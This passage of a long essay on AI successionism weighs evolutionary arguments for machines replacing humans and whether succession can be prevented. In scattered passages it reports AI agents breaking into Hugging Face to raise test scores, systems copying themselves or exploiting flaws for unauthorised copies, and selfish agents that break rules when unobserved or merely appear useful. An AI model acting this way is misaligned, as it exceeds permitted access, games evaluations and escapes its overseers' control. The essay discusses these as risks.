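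A deal would also need ways to check compliance, and these take time to develop. Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Amodei and Pachocki, asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. People who disagree about whether to slow down could still support this, because without such tools governments could not enforce a pause even if they all wanted one.

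## Whether evolution shows what is good

Several successionists and accelerationists doubt that slowing AI could be right because they see AI as the next step in evolution. De Garis's Cosmists want to climb the evolutionary ladder, Sutton counts designed minds as a new stage of the universe, and the e/acc notes urge people to follow the universe's "will". All of them infer what people should want from claims about where things are heading. Victorian writers reasoned about human society in the same way soon after Darwin published his theory.

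### Spencer and Huxley

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879) he argued that conduct evolves as bodies do. In his account, simple animals do little to preserve themselves, more evolved animals preserve themselves better and also protect their young, and the most evolved conduct preserves one's own life, one's children's lives and other people's lives. He thought such conduct was possible only where people had stopped fighting and helped one another, and he concluded that the most evolved conduct is also the best. But he opposed state help for the poor because he thought it interfered with progress towards this peaceful ideal.

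T. H. Huxley, the biologist who had done most to defend Darwin in public, answered this kind of reasoning in his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He agreed that moral feelings had evolved, but so had immoral ones, so the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. His reply also works against succession, because people's wish to stay in charge is a product of evolution too. Telling them to follow evolution therefore gives them no reason to side with AI against that wish.

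Huxley partly blamed the word "fittest", which sounds like "best" but means only best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, he said, the fittest survivors might be lichens, diatoms and the microbes that turn snow red. He thought societies improve by resisting the struggle for existence, restraining the strong and trying to make as many people as possible fit to survive. He thought people could resist nature even though they are part of it. He agreed that human intelligence is akin to whatever drives the rest of the universe, but pointed out that shepherds and farmers have used it to change nature.

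### From fact to value

David Hume had noticed the logical gap long before Spencer. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* he observed that writers on morals pass from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. The argument from evolution to succession has such a gap:

1. Evolution is moving towards more powerful intelligence.
2. AI will be a more powerful intelligence than humanity.
3. Therefore people should help AI to take over.

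Even if both premises are true, nothing follows about what anyone should do. The argument also needs the premise that people should help along whatever evolution is moving towards, which is hard to believe once stated. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter, but that outcome would not be good. A reader's comment beneath the e/acc notes makes a similar point about the will of the universe, describing a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nitrogen and phosphorus will nourish younger living things.

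In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore went further than Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains that he thought goodness was simple and could not be analysed in non-moral terms. He called the attempt to do so the "naturalistic fallacy", and found it in Spencer as well as in philosophers who equate goodness with pleasure. By his reasoning, if "good" simply meant "more evolved", asking whether a more evolved thing is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people can sensibly ask that question, as Huxley did.

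Moore's test proves less than he wanted. Before chemists analysed water, people could sensibly ask whether it was H₂O, even though it was. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property that people do not yet recognise. But nobody has evidence comparable to the chemists' that being good is the same as being more evolved, and Huxley's lichens and Bostrom's plague count against that claim.

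The e/acc notes also confuse facts with values when they predict that people will come to see human-centred ethics as they now see geocentrism, the belief that the Sun circles the Earth. Astronomers could refute geocentrism with telescope observations, but a person can prefer a human future to a machine one without being wrong about astronomy or biology.

### The repaired argument

A successionist can close the gap by saying what is good before mentioning evolution:

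1. Complexity, knowledge or conscious experience is good.
2. Evolution, if it continues through AI, will produce far more of it.
3. So people have a reason to help AI along, unless something else outweighs it.

This argument avoids Hume's objection, and some successionists already use it. Faggella describes consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that carries it for now. His view depends on the value of consciousness and would be just as strong if Darwin had been wrong. The repaired argument uses evolution only to predict what will happen, and its moral claim comes from the first premise. If people could get more of the good thing by steering AI than by leaving it to evolve, the argument would support steering.

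The premise also requires that what evolution increases is actually good. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Dan Hendrycks, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who finds grandeur in being part of a scheme that leads the universe from lower to higher complexity. But complexity can be horrible. The lancet liver fluke, one of the paper's examples, infects an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal swallows the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. The fluke's life is far more intricate than a free-living worm's, but that doesn't make it better. Knowledge is a stronger candidate, though a perfect library seems to be worth little on a planet without readers.

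Conscious experience is the most plausible of the three, but it includes pain. Huxley thought suffering grew with the complexity of animals and was greatest in civilised people, who can regret the past and dread the future. So the successionist has to start from the premise that *good* experience is good, and then show that evolution will produce more happiness than misery. Hendrycks also quotes Sutton as expecting superhuman AI to be "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad". If Sutton means this literally, he can no longer claim that such AI would be an improvement.

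### Whether evolution has a direction

The second premise of the repaired argument is a prediction, and the history of life seems to support it, since early life was single-celled and there are now whales and humans. Boudry and Friederich, two philosophers who have written on selection among AI systems, say that many early predictions of machine succession relied on the idea that natural selection drives life towards perfection. Biologists gave up that idea long ago, but some still think evolution has a more limited direction.

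The best evidence is in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), where John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry describe eight changes in how living things are organised and pass on information. According to the list in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, self-copying molecules gathered into simple cells, separate replicators joined into chromosomes, life changed from RNA to DNA, and complex cells and sex appeared. Many-celled bodies, animal colonies and human societies with language came later. Lineages rarely reverse these changes, and later transitions build on earlier ones, so complexity can accumulate.

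AI could be part of another transition. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg's suggestion that humans and AI may one day function as a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes did when they fused to form the first complex cell. Such a merger would suit transhumanists better than successionists. In April 2026 Szathmáry, one of the two men who defined the major transitions, wrote with the virus biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels that evolving AI might bring about a new one. He told the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that AI might then "replace or at least dominate humans", and he wants regulation to prevent it.

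The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould denied that evolution tends towards complexity. In *Full House* (1996) he compared it to a drunkard staggering along a pavement with a wall on one side and a gutter on the other. The drunkard has no preference for the gutter, but will end up there because the wall blocks the other way. Life began near the minimum complexity a living thing can have, so at first it could become more complex but not much simpler.

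In a simple model, average complexity rises although nothing pushes any lineage upwards. Many lineages start at the minimum complexity, and each step raises or lowers a lineage's complexity by one unit with equal probability, except at the minimum, where it can only rise. After *n* steps, the average height above the minimum is about √(2*n*/π), which is 8 units after 100 steps and 80 after 10,000. The highest complexity reached by any lineage rises faster. The most common lineages stay near the minimum, just as bacteria are still the most common living things.

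If evolution drove lineages towards greater complexity, those well above the minimum level of complexity should gain it more often than they lose it. The biologist Daniel McShea checked this in 1993 by measuring the backbones of ancestral and descendant mammals, and found nearly as many decreases in complexity as increases. Parasites often lose structures altogether. Huxley mentions *Lernaea*, a limbless, wormlike creature whose relatives are active animals with many limbs.

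The transitions do not refute Gould's model, because they are rare and most lineages never went through the later ones. In an article for Stuff, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks counts seven or eight in nearly four billion years. A successionist who cares only about the most complex thing alive could accept the model, since maximum complexity still rises in it. But the model gives no reason to expect that whatever becomes most complex next will be conscious or descend from anything people build.

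Bostrom adds a reason to distrust the record itself. He calls the belief that evolution's past success makes it a safe guide to the future the "Panglossian view", after the foolish optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. If life on 99.9% of the planets where it begins died out before thinking observers evolved, every such observer would still live on one of the other planets and look back on an unbroken run of success. They would see the same thing if success were almost certain everywhere, so the observation is not evidence for either hypothesis over the other. Details of the history, such as how long each step took, might still be informative, but Bostrom leaves them for others to examine.

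### Three conditions and some arithmetic

The process behind evolution is indifferent to value too. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that are enough for natural selection to occur:

- **Variation.** Individuals differ in their traits.
- **Inheritance.** Later individuals resemble the earlier ones they came from.
- **Differences in reproduction.** Some kinds leave more successors than others.

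None of the conditions requires genes or living things. Hendrycks illustrates them with web browsers. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Chrome's design spread further when Microsoft later built its Edge browser on the same technology.

Suppose one type of AI makes up 1% of the population and leaves 5% more copies per round than everything else. At the start there is one of it for every 99 others, and each round multiplies that ratio by 1.05. After *n* rounds the ratio is

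(1/99) × 1.05^*n*

The type reaches half the population when the ratio is 1, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 rounds. It reaches 99% after about 188 rounds, which is almost two centuries at one round a year but less than four years at one a week. The result is the same whether the type is unusually kind or unusually good at lying, because the calculation does not include moral worth.

### Competition that removes what people value

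Bostrom argues that, because of this indifference, evolution could keep producing complexity and intelligence while destroying everything that made them worth having. In one of his scenarios, people copy their minds onto computers. The copies find it cheaper to buy skills than to keep them, so they rent one module for arithmetic, another for language and eventually one to run their personal lives. Those who insist on doing these things themselves lose out to the rest. The resulting economy could be richer and more intricate than any before it and have nobody conscious in it. Bostrom admits that bundles of skills resembling a human mind might prove the most efficient, but he sees no good reason to count on it.

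In his other scenario the workers remain conscious but spend all their time on drudgery that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. People enjoy jokes, friendship, music and games because ancestors with those tastes left more descendants. The same tastes might handicap a mind that can copy itself in seconds.

Present comforts are poor evidence that evolution favours good lives, because people are not now doing what would maximise their descendants. If they were, Bostrom notes, men would donate as much sperm as they could. Incomes have risen for two centuries because economies grew faster than populations. AIs that could double their numbers in days would soon outgrow the economy, and incomes would fall.

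Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as displays. They might if clever minds showed off with poetry, much as peacocks grow extravagant tails that only a healthy bird can sustain. But much display in nature serves to attract mates, which copied minds would not need. They could also have an auditor certify their abilities, as a lender today checks a borrower's bank statement instead of judging wealth by a watch. And some extravagant displays are worthless in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies at which the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest destroyed large amounts of wealth to compete for status.

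Bostrom separates dying out from falling behind. Suppose two societies start at the same size, and one grows at 3% a year while the other grows at 2% because it spends more on leisure and art. After a century the slower society has about 27% of the total wealth, and after five centuries less than 1%. Yet it is seven times richer after the first century than at the start. If its property were safe, its members might not mind falling behind. Bostrom thinks the outcome would be terrible anyway, because the faster society would have taken resources across the universe that could have supported better lives. He also doubts that a society with under 1% of the wealth could keep its property safe.

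Bostrom's remedy is to change which kinds of mind succeed. A government could tax the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidise minds that stay whole, so that a life worth living is no longer a competitive disadvantage. A single country that did this would fall behind its rivals, so Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could do it, meaning a world order with one decision-maker at the top. This could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. He claims only that nobody has grounds for confidence that the two bad scenarios will not happen, not that either is likely. The e/acc notes assert that unconscious minds would lose out, but they give no argument that would justify such confidence.

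### Hendrycks on selfish machines

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks AI development already meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Armies, companies and private users want different things, so there will be many kinds of AI agent. New systems inherit code, data and training methods from old ones, or learn by imitating them. Firms copy and extend the systems that do well and drop the others.

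He expects this process to favour selfishness, by which he means any behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. A male lion is selfish in this sense when he kills cubs that other males fathered, as often happens, because the mother will then mate with him sooner. Such killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths. An AI agent that never breaks the law would do slightly worse than one that breaks it only when nobody will notice. An agent that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. If one system is easy to switch off and another has become part of a firm's daily operations, the firm will switch off the first, and the second will survive to influence the next generation.

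Animals evolve to help others, mostly when the others are relatives or can return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that kinship or reciprocity would protect people from AIs far more capable than humans. Building a few well-behaved systems would not be enough either, since other developers would build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them.

Hendrycks finds the views of Page, Schmidhuber and Sutton alarming, and accuses them of confusing evolution with progress. He argues that unchecked selection would be bad even for the machines they regard as humanity's successors, because it could lock them into endless arms races. He also argues that wanting to fill the universe with intelligence does not justify hurrying. He estimates that slowing down would mean losing at most a few galaxies a year, which is negligible compared with the risk of ruining the whole future by rushing.

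### Dogs, buyers and breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. Yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by keeping aggressive ones from breeding. The typical results of natural selection come from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. But developers, regulators and customers choose which AI systems get successors, and most of them want obedience.

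The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, makes the disagreement more exact. It gives the change in the average level of a trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/w̄

Here *z* is how selfish a system is, *w* is the number of successors it leaves, Δ*z* is the difference in selfishness between a system and its successors, and a bar marks an average. The first term on the right measures selection. It is positive if more selfish systems leave more successors, as Hendrycks expects, and negative if buyers and developers reject them, as Boudry and Friederich expect. The second term covers changes between generations, including any that engineers make on purpose. Lewontin's conditions do not determine the sign of either term.

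Breeders can stop selfishness from spreading without catching every selfish system. Suppose a selfish system would leave 5% more copies than others, but inspectors remove a share *d* of selfish systems in each round. Selfishness spreads only if 1.05 × (1 − *d*) is greater than 1, so catching one selfish system in 20 is enough to stop it. If selfish systems would leave 50% more copies, inspectors would have to catch more than one in three. But this assumes that all selfish systems are equally easy to catch. If a few can reliably pass inspection, removing the others leaves those few with less competition.

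Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair objection to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but it doesn't address the concern that selfishness might arise in some other way, such as from training. They also warn that a domesticated system need not be safe, since breeders have produced fighting dogs and armies will want lethal AI.

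The August 2026 paper *Instrumental succession* supports the two philosophers' general outlook. It argues that people are wrong to expect AI to behave like an organism, because natural selection gave animals goals that serve reproduction, while engineers have made AI for other purposes.

### The dispute of 2026

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry reopened the argument in an April 2026 paper. Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without people directing it. They think the analogy with farm animals is falsely reassuring because farmers chose animals for traits like fur and milk, which don't affect whether a farmer can control the animal. Developers choose AI for its intelligence, and people have been able to control animals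 because of their own superior intelligence.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that programmers have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess computer has no information about the world beyond the board. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had been selected for doing well on long tasks, and their developers did not want agents that would break in. Similarly, bulldog breeders selected for flat faces and unintentionally produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

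Researchers already use selection to build AI. Boudry describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that keeps an archive of programs for writing software. It picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the new version on standard coding problems. Programs that score well can produce offspring, which may also be better at modifying themselves. Müller and his co-authors see this as moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, so it is still breeding. He contrasts it with Tierra, an older experiment in which small programs competed for memory and processing time without anyone judging them. Parasitic programs evolved in Tierra, followed by others that lived off those parasites.

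The two sides also disagree about models that anyone can download and alter. Müller and his co-authors say that selection by thousands of users looks more like ecology than animal breeding, since some users will prefer systems that are addictive or that slip past filters. Boudry replies that medieval farmers were not centrally organised either, and that breeders with different tastes produce many kinds of dog rather than one dominant kind. He blames harmful systems on the people who want them, as one blames tobacco companies for cigarettes. He may be right about who is to blame, but the harmful systems would still spread.

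In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added that breeders can judge an AI only by its outward behaviour, and that no amount of such testing can rule out a rare catastrophic failure. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that this is not yet the result of evolution. Selection cannot act on identical copies, so an escaped system would also have to change as it spread. A system that could rewrite its own instructions or retrain itself could do that.

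Nobody in this dispute thinks blind selection among AIs would be acceptable. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry even complains that people who worry about AI pay too little attention to evolution, which is known to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. He expects some systems to escape eventually and accepts that they would be hard to eliminate, because each attempt would spare the ones best at evading it, as antibiotics spare resistant bacteria. But he predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting the escaped ones. That works only while the obedient AIs are at least roughly as capable as the escaped ones. Boudry concedes in a footnote that humans, with their superior intelligence, drove several large animal species to extinction.

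Rana and Singh (2026) say in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeding and ecosystems is useful, but that regulators cannot apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose testing both what a model can do and whether the whole system around it can evolve. Boudry describes the present more accurately, because developers still decide which frontier models get successors. But that control could be lost before anyone agrees on how to measure it, so Müller and his colleagues make the better argument for guarding it.

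### Design in place of replication

Sutton's own account weakens the appeal to evolution. He told Patel that design may replace replication. If it does, even a good record for natural selection would not be evidence that people can trust design.

Hendrycks might answer that design does not end selection. Inheritance does not require exact copying, and designers borrow from earlier designs and abandon the ones that fail. But the more the designers decide, the more of the change comes from the second term of the Price equation, which depends on what they are trying to make and how well they understand it. A successionist can then no longer say that evolution chose the successor, because somebody will have chosen it. That person could have chosen differently, so other people can reasonably ask for a justification.

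Boudry and Friederich think that AIs able to improve themselves would probably plan their own development according to explicit criteria, which would make the process no more blind than dog breeding. Those criteria would come from the AIs' existing values, and the earliest of these AIs will have got their values from training by people, whether or not those people understood what they were instilling.

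## Whether succession can be avoided

If people choose an AI's design, they can also choose not to build it. Richard Sutton thinks refusing would make no lasting difference, because somebody else would build it and succession to AI is inevitable. He gives four premises: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will go on to exceed human-level intelligence, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. The first premise describes the present, and the other three are predictions.

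### Who would have to agree

Sutton is right that no government can give orders to every AI laboratory and that people disagree about how the world should be run. But his argument depends on a stronger claim, that nobody could arrange to hold AI back. Holding it back would only require the parties able to build it to agree on that one point. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about most things, yet they signed a treaty limiting defences against nuclear missiles that lasted thirty years.

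The number of parties that would have to agree depends mostly on hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 paper, points out that a few dozen advanced factories make the chips that AI progress relies on. Most of the companies at the frontier are American or Chinese. If those two governments, the leading companies and the countries that host the chip industry agreed to stop, Sutton's premise would be false in the sense his argument needs, even without a world government.

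A slowdown by one country alone might be enough for a while. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models and reuse methods that American companies have already shown to work, so they would have less to copy if the Americans slowed down. It seems the United States could slow down for some months and stay ahead, but a lead of about a year cannot last through a slowdown of many years.

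Any such agreement would also become harder to enforce over time. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds every year. After five years, training one would take about 400 chips. For that reason, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) restricts some research as well as chips.

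Leaders may also be unwilling to prevent succession. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the AI Futures Project's plan for a joint American and Chinese pause reads "a bit like a fairy tale". That may be a fair judgement of today's politicians, but Sutton has to show that leaders can't prevent succession, which is a stronger claim than that they won't.

### Building without understanding

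As of late 2026, developers have made machines more intelligent without first working out how intelligence works. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contrasts nuclear weapons, which rested on well-tested physics, with AI research, which often advances by "atheoretical tinkering". This record gives little support to Sutton's forecast that researchers will understand intelligence. His conclusion does not depend on that forecast, because succession only requires that somebody be able to build the successor. But a successor that nobody understood would be harder to welcome.

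Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make the best case that somebody will build AI that could succeed humans. They argue that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. On the same day in 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a telephone patent and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical device. They estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. If one laboratory refuses to look for a new AI method, another will probably find it.

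This is persuasive about discovery. It says less about use, since people can know how to make something and still not make it.

### Past human level

AI development has no obvious human-level point at which developers would stop. Models already outperform experts in parts of mathematics but do worse than ordinary people at some other tasks, so no single model is likely to match people at everything before other models exceed them.

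Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models helped. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

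Superintelligence is still a forecast. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *The future of AI is already written*, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50%. Kokotajlo also campaigns for a pause, so he evidently sees his forecast as describing what will happen if nobody intervenes. Sutton treats the same kind of forecast as certain to come true whatever people do.

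### Whether intelligence brings power

Sutton told Patel that he likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". The definition doesn't specify whose goals those are. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb were among the cleverest people alive, but the American government decided how to use it. If intelligent systems gain power as Sutton expects, they must either seek it themselves or be given it by someone.

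AI systems might seek money, computers and freedom from interference without valuing them for their own sake, because these are useful for almost any goal. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of test scores. This is a good reason to worry about badly trained systems, but it does not show that every intelligent system will behave this way.

People might also give power away under the competitive pressure that handoverists describe. Barnett and colleagues expect any nation that doesn't adopt AI to quickly fall far behind. But this pressure lasts only while rivals cannot agree on limits, so it depends on the same political question as Sutton's claim about authority.

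Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Sutton counts a takeover by "AI-enabled, augmented humans" as succession, so a future in which people kept power with the help of AI might count. He also gives no date, so succession in either 2028 or 2528 would prove him right, though the difference would matter greatly to anyone alive now.

Calling succession "inevitable" also implies near-certainty. If the four premises were independent, someone 90% sure of each would be only 66% sure of all four, and would need to be about 97% sure of each to be 90% sure of all four. This is only a rough check on how much confidence the word requires, because the premises are not really independent and succession could come about in some other way if one of them failed.

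### Technologies that people held back

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have restrained some technologies, such as nuclear power and human cloning. But they argue that nuclear power had substitutes such as coal and gas, and that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains, and they cite nuclear weapons as an example.

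The legal scholar Matthijs Maas is less pessimistic. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that people remember the weapons states built and forget the ones they abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust", and states dropped most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. This history complicates the example Barnett and colleagues rely on, but it offers limited reassurance about AI. The world has survived with nine nuclear powers, but it might not survive even one developer building an uncontrollable superintelligence.

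Four cases from biology allow a closer comparison.

**Recombinant DNA.** In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other scientists published a letter asking colleagues to stop until they had assessed the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume under safety rules. The American government issued guidelines in 1976, but *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records complaints that they did not bind research without government funding. By December 1978, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, revised guidelines suggested placing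 the burden of proof on people who wanted special precautions.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Berg as writing that 33 years of experiments had passed "without reported incident". *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) adds that local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry grow there. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for pausing to write rules but a poor one for giving up a technology, because the scientists waited about seven months and then went ahead with their experiments.

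**Heritable gene editing.** In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No rush of imitators followed, though a skilled team with access to a fertility clinic could have tried. But most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already screen their embryos, so they had little to gain from editing. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money to develop embryo editing, which suggests that this restraint may not last.

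The Biological Weapons Convention came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. The treaty had no inspectors, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. Still, most other states did not develop biological weapons, partly because germs are unreliable and can infect the side using them.

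Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A "mirror" bacterium, built from the opposite forms, might escape immune systems and natural predators. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards creating mirror bacteria, warned of this in the journal *Science* and recommended that nobody make them. They thought it would take at least a decade before anyone could. Chemists can make useful mirror-image drugs without mirror bacteria, so researchers are giving up little, and nobody has yet had to resist the temptation to make them.

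| Technology | Who could build it | How visible the work is | What it promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Many biology laboratories | Fairly visible, through grants and publications | New medicines and basic knowledge |
| Heritable gene editing | A skilled team with a fertility clinic | Easy to hide until a birth | Little beyond embryo screening for most couples |
| Biological weapons | Many states | Easy to disguise as medical research | An unreliable weapon |
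| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Small laboratories would be easy to miss | Some knowledge, and drugs mostly obtainable in other ways |
| Frontier AI | A few companies, mainly in two countries | Data centres and chip factories are conspicuous, but new algorithms are not | Huge profits and military advantages, soon |

AI's builders and visibility should make it easier to restrain than most of these technologies, but its expected benefits make restraint harder. Maas notes that restraint came more easily when a technology had a long and uncertain path with no profit along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judges these conditions absent or weaker for AI, which earns money at every step.

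States that held back would still get some of these benefits. Semafor argues that current models could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today.

### The slowdown of 2026

AI companies have begun to show some restraint. OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on 28 September over safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data.

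*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. He says no incident prompted the decision, and calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and that more than 100 others are following. Smaller-scale research continues.

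Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic has postponed one training run but not the research that makes later models better.

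Waiting periods have a larger effect in the same model because they apply again to each new system. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that repeating this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up its own development.

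Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider can verify the delay, since only Anthropic knew the original date and Anthropic will decide when to start. It also found that Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. That disclosure makes the announcement look less like news but more likely to be true, because false statements to investors carry legal risks.

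The delay is evidence against the strictest form of inevitability, in which competition leaves a company no choice, but it isn't evidence that one company can change the outcome. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, and therefore an agreement with China. Nobody has tried this yet, so any claim that it would fail is also a prediction.

### Why people who build AI believe they cannot stop

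The developer who told Teslo that he saw no alternative to AI rule also said that superintelligence was something "we cannot stop at this point". Politicians have said similar things. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which examines Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal as saying of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, offers an explanation in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He treats ideas as things that spread, change and compete, whether or not they are true. An idea can spread because it relieves a conflict between other beliefs. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and they also think of themselves as good people. They may be sad that machines could make human achievements obsolete, and they do not want to be on the wrong side of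 history. They have also learned from the past few centuries that technology usually makes life better.

A belief that eases all these tensions at once will do well among people who feel them. If succession is inevitable, AI builders are not to blame for it, and if it is also good, they are heroes. Kulveit thinks such a belief can arise without anyone designing it, because people recombine old ideas and pass on the versions that feel right. He expects the pressure to be greatest among people closest to the work. Some relieve it in other ways, by deciding that the risk is small or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. He adds that chatbots can now spread such ideas too.

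The Cosmos Institute calls the belief "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born, and likewise complains that it excuses people from responsibility. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", so they believe people can affect at least the timing.

None of this shows that the belief is false. A comforting belief can still be true, as when a doctor correctly tells a patient that an illness is harmless. Kulveit says he is explaining why successionist ideas spread, not judging whether they are true, and he puts his arguments against them in an appendix. A commenter on his essay objects that someone could write much the same thing about AI safety, whose supporters also see themselves as heroes. Kulveit replies that he has similar concerns about beliefs in AI doom.

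His account makes the builders' agreement weaker evidence that succession is inevitable. Suppose 80% of them would call it inevitable if it were, and 60% would say so even if it were not, because the belief is comforting. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that succession is inevitable should then raise that estimate only to about 57% on hearing a builder say it is. Builders know things that outsiders don't, but mainly about what machines will be able to do, not about whether governments can agree to stop the builders.

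People who think a pause is impossible will not prepare for one, which can also help make their belief true. The laboratory employees who asked in July for tools to slow AI took a different view. In their letter, which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they acknowledge that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but they treat this as a reason to prepare to slow down together.

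## What goes wrong with no controller and with too few

Slowing AI down together would mean giving somebody the power to stop it. If everyone can act alone, nobody can stop the one who does harm, but a small group with the sole power to act may do as it likes. How many people should have that power depends on which of these failures is worse.

### Three holders

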